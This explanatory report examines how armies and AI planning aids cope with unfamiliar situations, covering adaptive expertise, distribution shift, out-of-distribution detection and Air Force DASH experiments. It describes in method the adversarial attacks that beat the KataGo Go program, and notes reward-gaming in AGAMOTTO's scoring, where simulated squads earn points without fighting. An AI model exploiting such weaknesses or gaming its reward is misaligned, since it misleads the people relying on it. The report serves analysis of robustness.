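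StrategyPage's *Book Review* describes Finkel's four conditions for adapting to a new problem, three of which are kinds of flexibility. Conceptual and doctrinal flexibility means that an army maintains more than one way of fighting and lets officers question the official one. Organisational and technological flexibility comes from having a variety of units and weapons, so that something already in the inventory may suit the new problem. Cognitive and command flexibility depends on leaders who will change their minds and let subordinates experiment. The fourth condition is a way to learn lessons quickly and pass them on during the fighting.

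Israel's army in 1973 met only some of these conditions. It had neglected infantry and artillery, so tank crews lacked the most obvious defence against soldiers with missiles, which was to shell them. But junior officers were free to improvise, and lessons spread quickly by word of mouth. Finkel contrasts this with the British army in North Africa, whose tanks kept charging German anti-tank guns for more than a year.

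Finkel's theory rests on seven cases, four of recovery and three of failure. He knew how each case had ended when he looked for its causes, and it is easy to call an army flexible after it has recovered. Some armies also had more time to adapt than others. France fell in six weeks in 1940, and a more flexible French army might still have run out of time. The theory is useful as a list of things that help, but seven cases are too few to show how much each one matters or whether an army needs all of them.

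### Routine and adaptive expertise

Individuals differ in a similar way. In 1986, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who also understand why the procedures work and can change them. If there are no eggs, a cook who knows what eggs do in a cake can look for a substitute, while one who has only memorised the recipe may not know what to use instead.

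The Sagger anti-tank missile shows why knowing how a weapon works could matter in war. Soldiers who know only that it hits tanks at long range can do little except stay away. If they also know that an operator steers it by hand and must keep it in sight, they have a reason to shoot at the operator.

Experiments on whether experts cope with changed rules have had mixed results. In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge players play against a computer under modified rules. Superficial changes, such as new names for the suits, disrupted novices more than experts, while a structural change, such as a new rule for who leads each round, disrupted experts more. The experts still played better overall. Another experiment found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the water level in a tilted glass, but a more carefully controlled repetition found that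 they were better.

Bilalić and colleagues object that such studies prove little about experts, because changing the rules of bridge creates a new game in which nobody is an expert. This is a fair point about chess and bridge, where someone announces the rules. In war, the enemy changes them without telling anyone, and commanders have to keep leading subordinates who still treat them as experts. For commanders, the more relevant finding is that bridge players' experience kept much of its value after the rules changed, but the experts took longer to adjust.

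### Training officers to adapt

The U.S. Army Research Institute, which paid for Klein's early field studies, also tried to teach adaptive thinking directly, by which it meant how an officer thinks when something unexpected happens during a planned operation. It developed a programme called Think Like a Commander, whose designers took the method from Soviet chess schools. Those schools drilled students in the habits of Grandmasters until the habits became automatic.

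The programme drills officers in what to consider but leaves open what to do, so it need not produce the fixation seen in the chess experiments. Its eight themes include keeping sight of the mission's purpose, treating the enemy as a thinking opponent and considering how long things take. The designers hoped that once officers checked these points by habit, they would have more attention left for whatever was new.

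In each exercise, students watch a few minutes of video presenting a tactical problem and list everything a commander should consider before deciding. An instructor leads a discussion. The students then compare their lists with about 16 key points chosen by a panel of experienced commanders and see which themes they neglected.

Shadrick and Lussier (2004), in *Assessment of the Think Like a Commander Training Program*, followed 24 captains through seven of these exercises. The average number of key points they found rose from 6.21 to 10.33 out of 16, while the time allowed fell from 15 minutes to three. The captains marked their own work, but an expert who checked it confirmed 82% to 93% of the points they claimed.

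The trial had no untrained group for comparison. Everyone also did the exercises in the same order, so the later ones may have been easier, although expert ratings suggested they weren't. A more basic problem is that students who see the panel's list six times will learn what sort of answer earns a mark, so some of the improvement may have been in skill at this exercise rather than at command.

The institute then tested whether the exercises measured skills that mattered in the field. Shadrick, Lussier and Fultz (2007), in *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Performance*, gave three of the exercises to 143 officers, from lieutenants to lieutenant colonels, without training them first. Officers who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan found 40% of the key points, and the others found 33%. This is some evidence that the test measures a useful skill, although the two groups may have differed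 in other ways. Lieutenants who had served there did no better than those who had not, perhaps because they did not know enough tactics to learn from what they saw.

Shadrick and colleagues also compared these officers with the captains from the earlier trial. By the end of seven short training exercises, the captains were finding 65% of the key points, while the untrained lieutenant colonels averaged 39%. These scores are not directly comparable, because the captains worked on different problems and instructors had explained the eight themes to them beforehand. The captains had already matched the lieutenant colonels' 39% in their first exercise, before practice or feedback could have helped them. Shadrick and colleagues do not claim that the captains could command as well as a lieutenant colonel.

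Shadrick and Lussier did not test whether the gains carried over to more realistic tasks, and doubted that seven exercises were enough to make any habit automatic. The title of another report from the institute, Shadrick's *Positive transfer of adaptive battlefield thinking skills* (2007), suggests that the skills do transfer.

A different course did worse when the institute tested it on an unfamiliar mission. In *Training Platoon Leader Adaptive Thinking Skills in a Classroom Setting*, Pleban, Vaughn and colleagues (2011) had new infantry lieutenants plan an attack and then revise the plan twice as their orders changed. After the first change, an instructor gave most of them a lecture on the principles behind the revisions. All of them then planned a stability operation, which had a very different purpose from the attack. The lecture made no significant difference to their planning on any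 of the tasks, and those who had not been given it were generally happier with the course.

Pleban and colleagues blame the timetable, which allowed one day for everything. The comparison group had only ten people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Both groups also practised on the same changing orders, so comparing them reveals little about whether practice helps. Lieutenants who rated themselves as more creative and more confident tended to do better on the unfamiliar mission. If that pattern holds in larger groups, armies may gain something by choosing adaptable people as well as by training them.

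All these trials rely on experts to define a good answer. That works for difficult problems of a known type, but in a new situation the experts may be wrong too. In October 1973, a panel of Israeli armour officers would probably have rated a fast charge highly and marked down a student who wanted to wait for the artillery. Habits such as treating the enemy as a thinking opponent might still have helped, because they lead an officer to ask why the infantry on the canal bank were not running away.

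### What to compare an AI with

Commanders often recover from surprise, but slowly and unevenly, and soldiers die in the meantime. An armed force considering an AI for part of a decision should compare the AI with officers it has tested on the same problem, with the same information and time. No AI or officer would pass a comparison with an ideal general. Officers back from Iraq and Afghanistan missed 60% of what experts thought important when they had ten minutes with pencil and paper, a result that would make a planning aid look broken.

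In the 1973 war, Israeli tank crews were wrong on Saturday but had begun to correct themselves within days, without waiting for permission. A single score would leave out this correction, which is the most important part of the case. A fair comparison would also record how long it takes to notice that a judgment has stopped working, what the force loses in that time, and who can change the judgment. With an AI, the crews who first see the problem may have no way to change the model.

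## Why do AI systems fail outside the conditions they were trained on, and can they tell?

Developers usually test a model on examples held back from the same collection they used to train it. A good test score is real evidence about how the model will handle similar cases, but much weaker evidence about other cases, and some simple mathematics shows how much weaker.

### What a low error rate guarantees

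Let *x* stand for what the model receives, such as a drone image or a set of reports, and *y* for the right answer. The model's answer is *f(x)*, and the loss *L* is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Training cases come from a distribution *P*, which gives each combination of *x* and *y* a probability. Cases in the field come from another distribution, *Q*. The expected error under each is the average loss:

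*R(P)* = average of *L(f(x), y)* over cases drawn from *P*

*R(Q)* = average of *L(f(x), y)* over cases drawn from *Q*

Training lowers *R(P)* and testing estimates it, but neither uses data from *Q*. A model trained only on summer images of vehicles could label every summer image correctly and every winter image wrongly, and the summer data could not rule this out. *R(P)* would then be 0 and, in a winter campaign, *R(Q)* would be 1.

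A guarantee is possible only if someone can limit how much *Q* differs from *P*. If no case is more than *W* times as likely in the field as in training, then *R(Q)* is at most *W* × *R(P)*, because each error can become at most *W* times as common. For example, a model with a 1% error rate might always misjudge one type of ambush, which makes up one in 200 of its training cases. If the enemy notices that this ambush works and uses it in 60% of attacks, the model will be wrong at least 60% of the time. *W* is then 120, which limits the error rate only to 120%, and this is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. No value of *W* is large enough to cover a situation that never occurred in training.

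The mathematics shows only that a test score can't establish whether a model will fail in new conditions. Many models perform well when the changes are moderate.

### Changed inputs, changed meanings and missing categories

In the spring of 2024, Russian crews in Ukraine began welding large metal sheds over their tanks to protect them from drones. Soldiers called these vehicles turtle tanks. An image-recognition system should still label them as tanks, but images that had been rare or absent were now common. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Developers can usually fix it by collecting and labelling pictures of the covered tanks.

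The meaning of inputs can also change, as when a battalion's radio silence no longer signals a withdrawal. The distribution of inputs stays the same, but the right answers change. Training on more of the old data makes the problem worse because every old example reinforces the old meaning.

A third problem arises when the right answer isn't one of the model's labels. Both sides in Ukraine have used small ground robots to carry supplies or explosives. A classifier whose labels are tank, truck, car and background can only give a ground robot one of those four, all of them wrong, until someone notices the robots and adds a label.

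Wrong records can cause similar failures even in a familiar situation. Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish, writing for the think tank CEPA, recall that US planners in 2014 expected Iraqi forces to hold Mosul against a few thousand fighters. Many of the Iraqi soldiers existed only on the payroll, and retraining a model on the same payroll would not have helped.

### How fast battlefield data go stale

During the war in Ukraine, Russian forces learned to jam the satellite navigation signal that guides the Excalibur, an American artillery shell. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that, as a result, the share of shells hitting their targets fell from about 70% when Ukraine first used them to 6% six weeks later. Ukrainian assessments reported by the Washington Post described a slower decline, over some months, but also found that fewer than one shell in ten hit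 by the end.

A planning aid trained on data from the first few weeks would calculate that three shells give a 97% chance of at least one hit, which is correct if each shell has a 70% chance of hitting. If that chance falls to 6%, three shells give a 17% chance, and a commander who wanted 95% would need 49. The aid's recommendation would then be useless despite its correct arithmetic, because it would still assume a 70% hit rate. The targets on the screen would look the same as before, so they would not reveal the change.

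Some data age more slowly. A map of bridges may stay accurate for months, and an old picture of an uncovered tank still shows what one looks like. Data about whether a method works age fastest, because the enemy has a reason to make them wrong. This limits the value of having a large amount of data. Reuters reported in late 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers drone video from the front, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. The footage is an excellent record of what vehicles look like, but much of it predates the sheds and the drones that fly on fibre-optic cable.

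Frequent retraining helps, but each update takes time. If conditions change every six weeks, and it takes four weeks to gather and label new examples, retrain the model, test it and deploy it, then the model is current for two weeks in every six. Developers can shorten the delay by using fewer new examples or testing less, but then they know less about the model they are deploying.

Peacetime models can also become unreliable quickly, even when nobody is trying to defeat them. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that models which had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

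### Image classifiers

A typical image classifier computes a score for each label on a fixed list and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. It learns whatever features separate the labels in its training images, whether or not a person would use them. If most trucks in those images were on paved roads, the classifier may count a paved road as evidence for a truck.

Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston might not work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks very different. They add that users can sometimes, but not always, see that the system is getting worse. An analyst will notice if the software labels a lake as a building, but a building it fails to mark is much harder to notice because there is no label to check.

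Developers can list the countries, seasons, sensors and types of vehicle in a classifier's training images, and a commander can compare that list with the conditions where the classifier will be used. This catches many cases where the inputs have changed, but not those where familiar inputs now mean something different.

### Planners that learn from games, and enemies who look for the weak spot

Some planning software learns by playing a simulated game against itself many times. Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them, is the best place to see how such software fails, because Go programs are far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest program then available to the public, by training a second program solely to beat it. This took about 14% of the computing power used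 to train KataGo.

The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, which was set to play at a level much stronger than the best human players, yet amateurs easily beat the attacker. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often did not show that it was losing until one move before the capture. Searching for longer helped only a little. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

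In the notation above, KataGo's *P* consisted mostly of games between copies of a strong player, which rarely produce such rings. Ordinary opponents would rarely produce them either, so the average error stayed tiny. But an enemy chooses *Q*, so the relevant measure is the highest error rate it can cause without giving up more than it is willing to. The average error is almost no guide to that rate.

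The attackers could show KataGo any position and see its response, which a real enemy might not be able to do. But one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked program on a public server, and also beat Leela Zero, a different program. Meta and Mistral, two of the suppliers to NATO's version of Maven, have published models that anyone can download, so an enemy might be able to practise on something similar.

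People had used KataGo since 2019, many of them professionals. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, so years of good performance were poor evidence that it wasn't there.

This weakness has been difficult to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by launching new attacks on each one after it was in place.

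KataGo's developer had already tried the first, starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The program became almost immune to the original attack. New attackers then beat a December 2023 version in 65% of games with a different ring, and in 91% with an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The second trick worked less well when KataGo searched further ahead. The developer added examples of both attacks, and another attacker won 56% of games against the next version.

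For the second defence, the researchers had an attacker and a defender take turns improving over nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. The last attacker still won 42% of games against it at a very high setting, and a newly trained one won 81% at a lower setting, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. The third defence was to build a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was at fault. That program lost 78% of its games to a version of the same attack.

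The defences made attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of its games won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions. In a war, delaying the enemy's discovery of a weakness by six months may be as useful as removing it. But every defence looked excellent against the attacks it was built for. An armed force that tests a repaired system only against the attack that last beat it will get an encouraging result but learn very little about how the system would handle new attacks.

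Defenders can also look for weak spots. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for many different settings in which a game-trained program does badly, without training a new opponent each time. People can help because their blind spots differ from the programs'. The variations that kept defeating the Go programs were all about equally easy for a human to handle.

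The reward used in training can produce a similar weakness. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give the hypothetical case of a military decision aid that developers reward for decisions consistent with doctrine. It might do well in every exercise but badly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics. Knowing the doctrine could help an enemy find these weaknesses.

### Large language models

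A language model's training is broad, so fewer situations are new to it than to a vehicle classifier or a Go program, and it can often combine material from its training text in useful ways. But nobody can check a list of its training conditions, as they can for a classifier, because the text runs to trillions of words and developers seldom publish it. The model also writes as fluently about a situation that appears in none of its training documents as about one that appears in ten thousand.

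The 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 make it hard to defend the general claim that AI models fail when a situation differs from anything in their training. Solly and Tarshish write that in such situations "they fail", and until recently many people thought that the models could only repeat patterns from their training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and even the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

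Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A set of personal notes on that analysis, *gap between human frontier models*, lists two common faults. In the first, models understood what an action did in one place but did not infer a correct general rule from it. In the second, they applied an idea from a familiar game that did not fit, which resembles the chess players' trouble with the smothered mate.

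By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses long histories to fit. There, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that in the December results GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the fuller memory and 70.3% in the standard set-up, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

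OpenAI had noticed the same sensitivity in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history. On one game, no leading model had passed the first level in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with both settings on. An armed force therefore can't assume that a model's published score applies to the product it is buying. A contractor who saves money by discarding the model's reasoning between requests could deliver a much less adaptable aid that uses the same model.

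These scores are strong evidence that current models can learn unfamiliar rules quickly. But the games are also very favourable for learning, because their rules never change, the same action in the same position always has the same result, and nobody is trying to deceive the player. They meet the two conditions Kahneman and Klein set for learning a skill, stable cues and quick feedback. ARC Prize itself warns that the benchmark does not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

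Another, more important difference from war is that a model playing ARC-AGI-3 has no instructions and can tell that the rules are unfamiliar, so it has every reason to explore. A commander's staff who have watched the same radio traffic for months have no similar cue to look for something new.

### When nobody announces the change

From 2019 to 2023, the American defence research agency DARPA ran SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme on unannounced changes. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. Ten teams designed AI agents and six other teams tested them, and a strict separation kept the designers from learning what the changes would be. The tests used games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, image and activity recognition, and a separate military setting.

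An agent played a series of ordinary games until the testers changed something without saying so. The change lasted for the rest of the series and might be a new kind of object, a different goal or a new way for things to interact. In chess, for example, capturing an opponent's piece might now remove one of the player's own. The testers compared the agent's results after the change with those of an ordinary agent before it. According to *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), the board-game tests drew on a hidden library of about 45 to 50 changes, and each agent had to signal once it was confident that something had changed.

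*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports results for the most successful Monopoly agent at that stage. The agent played against three simple opponents, so an equal share of wins would be 25%. A detection counted only if the agent raised no false alarm before the change. The ranges cover easy, medium and hard versions of each type.

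| Change | Example | Detected | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard Monopoly | – | 76% |
| Attributes | Different rents or mortgage rates | 75–90% | 62–94% |
| Representation | Properties in other positions or colour sets | 32–52% | 75–82% |
| Classes | New kinds of property or action | 40–48% | 29–71% |

The agent kept a list of values such as rents and dice probabilities, compared them with what it observed, and updated its calculations when they differed. This probably explains why it was so good at detecting changes to attributes, which its designers had already recognized might vary. On the hard changes of class, it won 29% of games, little better than an equal share.

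The agent often won without detecting the change. It missed at least 48% of the changes of representation and still won about as often as before, because it read the board afresh each turn instead of relying on the old layout. On the hard changes of class, the best detection rate among its rivals was 24%, half the agent's 48%, yet their best win rate was 43%. Holder and colleagues also concluded from the whole programme that coping with a change did not directly depend on detecting it. Being able to identify the kind of change did not help much either.

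This means designers can sometimes make a system robust without solving detection. It helps a commander less, because an aid that copes with most changes but detects few of them gives no warning of the one it can't cope with. The programme also found no way to measure in advance how hard a change would be. Many of its changes would not count as new situations in the sense used here, since they left the best decision much the same. One set of changes to attributes raised the agent's win rate to 94%.

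SAIL-ON ended before today's language models existed, so its scores are out of date. Its method of hiding the changes from the AI systems' designers is still relevant, because a test can't measure how a system handles surprise if its designers knew what was coming. In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) set out to match the programme's types of change to military ones so that the same measurements could be made in military settings.

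### How software tries to notice that a situation is new

The simplest signal is the model's confidence. If a classifier's top label gets only 40%, the software can warn the user. Ambiguous images often produce low scores, but the percentages only compare the labels with one another. A classifier with no label for ground robots may label one "car" with 95% confidence because it looks much more like a car than a tank. In 2019, Matthias Hein and two colleagues proved that a common type of network becomes almost certain of its answer for nearly any input far enough from its training data. KataGo's 99% was a similar mistake. A language model can state its confidence in words, but those words come from the same training as its answer.

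Developers can also train several models from different random starting settings and look for disagreement, because the models tend to give different answers where the data leave the answer open. This method works less well when the models share a weakness. The ring attack, trained only against KataGo, also won a few games against two other Go programs it had never played, and a retrained version of the attack beat a program with a quite different network. Similarly, if five models have all learned that radio silence means the battalion is leaving, they will still agree on that after its meaning has changed.

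Another method measures how far an input is from the nearest training examples, usually using the features the model has learned. It may well flag a tank under a shed, but it may also flag every tank on the first snowy day, including those the model labels correctly. Related methods estimate how probable an input is, but these can go badly wrong. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to their own training photographs.

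Software can use any of these signals to abstain, which means declining to answer when the signal crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer wrong answers but leaves more questions for someone else. Solly and Tarshish note that an automated vehicle in a strange situation may freeze or carry on without recognising anything unusual, and that both are dangerous. During a river crossing, an aid that abstains is safer than one that invents an answer only if somebody has time to do the work instead.

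### Why some changes are impossible to detect

A detector that uses only inputs cannot reveal a change in their meaning if their distribution stays the same. It applies a fixed rule to each input to decide whether to raise an alarm, so it raises alarms at the same rate before and after the change. A better model or a larger computer would not help, because the inputs contain no information about the change. For example, if ceasefire talks change the purpose of an operation while conditions on the battlefield stay the same, a detector that uses only battlefield data will miss the change.

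Outcomes can reveal that a signal's meaning has changed when the inputs can't. Suppose silence has meant withdrawal nine times out of ten. If that were still true and the failures were independent, the chance of three failures in a row would be one in a thousand. Three observations may therefore be enough to detect a change, provided that somebody records what happened after each silence and compares it with the prediction. In war, each of those observations may be an attack that caught a unit unprepared.

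Detection can also be impossible when the inputs do change. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) proved several impossibility theorems for detectors that learn from familiar cases and must then spot unfamiliar ones. One difficulty is that some familiar and unfamiliar cases can look alike.

Suppose a detector is trained only on ordinary columns of vehicles, 20% of which drive without lights at night. It then meets 100 ordinary columns and 100 of an unfamiliar type. If five of the unfamiliar columns drive without lights, the best rule is to treat dark columns as ordinary, which causes five mistakes instead of the 20 an alarm would cause. If 60 of them do, the best rule is to raise the alarm, which causes 20 mistakes instead of 60. The training data are the same in both cases, so whichever rule the detector learns will be wrong in one of them, however many ordinary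 columns it trains on.

Fang also finds conditions under which detection is possible, and argues that some assumptions behind the negative results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish between learning in which one amount of data is enough for every problem and learning in which the amount needed may depend on the problem. Several of the negative results become positive under the second, weaker standard, which fits the experience that detectors often work reasonably well. But a commander facing an unknown change does not know which problem it presents, and so can't know beforehand whether the detector has had enough data.

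### What a good detector would be worth

Suppose a headquarters makes 1,000 decisions with an AI aid, and 20 of them involve new situations. A detector catches 80% of the new situations and raises false alarms on 5% of the other 980 decisions. It catches 16 new situations, misses four, and raises 49 false alarms, so about one in four of its 65 alarms is genuine.

A detector that catches 80% of new situations can still raise mostly false alarms, because familiar situations are so much more common that even a small share of them outnumbers the new ones. Officers who have checked three false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all. If the developers raise the threshold so that false alarms fall to 1% of familiar situations and detection falls to 50%, there are about 20 alarms and half are genuine. However, the detector then misses ten new situations instead of four.

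The value of an alarm also depends on how often new situations occur, which changes when a war starts or an enemy changes its methods. The same detector does the following if 200 of the 1,000 decisions are new:

| | 20 new decisions | 200 new decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 65 | 200 |
| Genuine alarms | 16 (25%) | 160 (80%) |
| New situations missed | 4 | 40 |
| Chance that a decision without an alarm is new | 0.4% | 5% |

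In the second column, alarms are far more trustworthy, and the absence of an alarm is about twelve times more dangerous. Staff who learned in quiet months that most alarms are false and that no alarm means no problem would be wrong about both in the first week of a war.

Even so, checking 65 alarms may be worthwhile if each takes a person only a few minutes, since the alternative is to check all 1,000 decisions. An alarm can trigger a hand-back, the return of the decision to a person, only if enough time is left when it comes. The 80% is also an average over whatever new situations the developers included in their tests. An enemy who obtains a copy of the detector will concentrate on the 20% it misses.

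## How well have AI planning aids done in military tests, and how new were the situations?

The U.S. Air Force has tested AI on work such as planning air strikes in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each DASH covers a narrow part of managing an air battle. Software teams get about two weeks to build tools for it, alongside the battle managers who will try them out.

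According to ExecutiveGov, battle managers in the first DASH, in 2025, played a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new tools. The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes. Some of that gain may have come from practice on the first scenario.

### Speed and errors in DASH 2

In July 2025, six companies and a team of military programmers built tools for "matching effectors", or choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. The scenario was a generic fight between red and blue forces, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

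Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that this makes the software about 400 times as fast per plan. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the software was 16 times as fast and produced 30 times as many solutions. The two officers may have been timing different parts of the job.

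They also seem to disagree about quality. Claude said some of the AI's plans would not have worked, and that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. In the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), officials described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true, because staff make mistakes too. In the next experiment, fewer than half of the plans people made were viable, so matching human performance may not be a high standard.

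Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and Ohlund said a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%. At 70% validity, about 90 of every 300 options would be invalid. The tools ranked their options, so nobody had to read all 300, but the quality of the top few therefore matters most, and neither officer reported it.

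The situation was not new to the software in any important way. Programmers often sat next to the battle managers during 45-minute practice runs and used their comments to improve the tools. It was partly new to the people, because the available weapons included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber systems. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to use them fully.

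### What the 97% in DASH 3 means

In DASH 3, in September 2025, the tools had a harder task. They had to generate whole courses of action, including supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kinds of problem, which ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. In the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Ohlund says 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

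The 97% score came from the best of seven tools, and the account gives no scores for the other six. The top score in a test tends to overstate how good that tool is, because it partly reflects luck. For example, if all seven tools produced valid plans 85% of the time and the judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 93%. Such luck could not explain a gap of 49 points, so the best tool probably did far better than the people at this task. But the result reveals little about how a typical tool would do, and the Air Force compared its best tool with people in general, not with their best crew.

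Ohlund gave more reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The people and the software received the same 20 or so pages of documents, including spreadsheets showing how likely missiles and jammers were to defeat each target. The people had an hour to solve the problems and were deliberately put under pressure, and they often forgot or misremembered what they had read. One was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reorganised every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The people might also have done better if someone had reorganised the documents for them.

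Neither account defines "viable" or describes anyone playing the plans out against an enemy. A plan can have enough fuel and the right jammer and still be what the enemy wants. Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

Breaking Defense describes the scenario and data as unfamiliar to both the people and the software, and it is true that the tools had no experience of such operations. But the documents supplied the important facts, and neither account suggests that any of them stopped being true, as the figure for the Excalibur shell's hit rate did in Ukraine. If the organisers of DASH 3 had secretly made the jammers less effective than listed in the spreadsheet, even a tool that used the spreadsheet without error would have had no reason to stop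 recommending them. The organisers did add weather problems by hand, such as closed airfields, but a planner can take an announced closure into account like any other known fact.

DASH 3 is therefore good evidence about situations that are new to the people but for which the software has the right data. Workable options in under a minute could greatly help a crew that doesn't know how to respond.

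### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026, the Air Force chained three tools together in an event called MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, another matched weapons to those actions, and a third added the supporting forces. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), a captain said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take, but the Air Force was still analysing the data. Chaining tools also lets mistakes spread, because if the first tool misidentifies a target, the other two will plan for the wrong one.

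Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes the laboratory's lead scientist for MASH on a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of plans during the second week. By then, the developers had revised their tools in response to the crews' comments, and the crews had practised with them. It is hard to say whether the revisions or the practice helped more, and a unit facing a new situation in war may have neither tools revised for it nor practice using them.

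Another DASH, in July 2026, included something closer to a new situation. The commander of the host squadron says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the scenarios reflected "real-time changes in the rules of engagement". Such changes may invalidate a plan that was right under the old rules. Ohlund adds that the programme is "moving beyond simple, reactive scenarios" towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which suggests that he sees the earlier scenarios as simple and reactive. The article gives no figures for how many plans were viable.

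### AGAMOTTO and other plan generators

The U.S. Army Cyber Institute is developing a tool for much smaller units. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes software that copies a squad leader's map, the squad and the expected enemy into a simulator, where it can play out the leader's plan or search for a better one. It searches by reinforcement learning, in which a simulated squad first moves at random, gets points for good results and gradually learns to repeat the actions that led to them. Corbett limited the search to six hours because small units seldom have longer to plan.

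The test was a very simple battle in which one squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy another in a digital copy of a training village in California, with no vehicles, artillery or aircraft. The software could play out a route that the leader had chosen, but it could not find a good plan of its own. Corbett tried five ways of training the software, each of which finished within four hours on an ordinary gaming computer. None met his standard for success, and in three of them neither squad lost anyone.

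Those three versions also earned the most points. Corbett thinks the training settled too early on a mediocre route, but the scoring may have contributed. Destroying the enemy squad was worth 5 points, and each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy was worth 0.002. A battle could last 5,000 steps, so if the squad made a decision at every step, it could earn up to 10 points by moving slowly toward the enemy without firing.

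AGAMOTTO trains afresh for each mission, so it doesn't depend on old battles resembling the next one. But its simulator contains only the enemy that the leader expects. If a second enemy squad is hiding in the village, the software will practise thousands of times against the first one alone. Corbett's next idea is to start the training from the leader's own plan, though he has not yet tested this. It could save a lot of time, but the search would then start from any misunderstandings in that plan.

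Evidence on other plan generators is also limited. *IFPV* (2026) combines several language-model agents with a simulator that checks their plans, and reports 19.4% higher mission success than a language model that planned in a single step. This suggests that dividing the work among agents and checking the plans helps, but the study did not compare the system with officers. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design without testing it, and notes that public evaluations of complete systems remain limited.

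In Brazil, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave four air force image analysts and an offline language model ten questions about the basics in a technical manual. The analysts averaged eight out of ten in 26.5 minutes, and the model scored eight in 7.1 minutes. The analysts already knew the manual and could consult it, so the test mostly involved finding and applying known information.

### Working out what the problem is

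Most of these tools start with a problem someone has already defined. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier step, mission analysis, in which a staff reads everything it has received and states the task, the limits on it, the staff's assumptions and what the commander still needs to find out.

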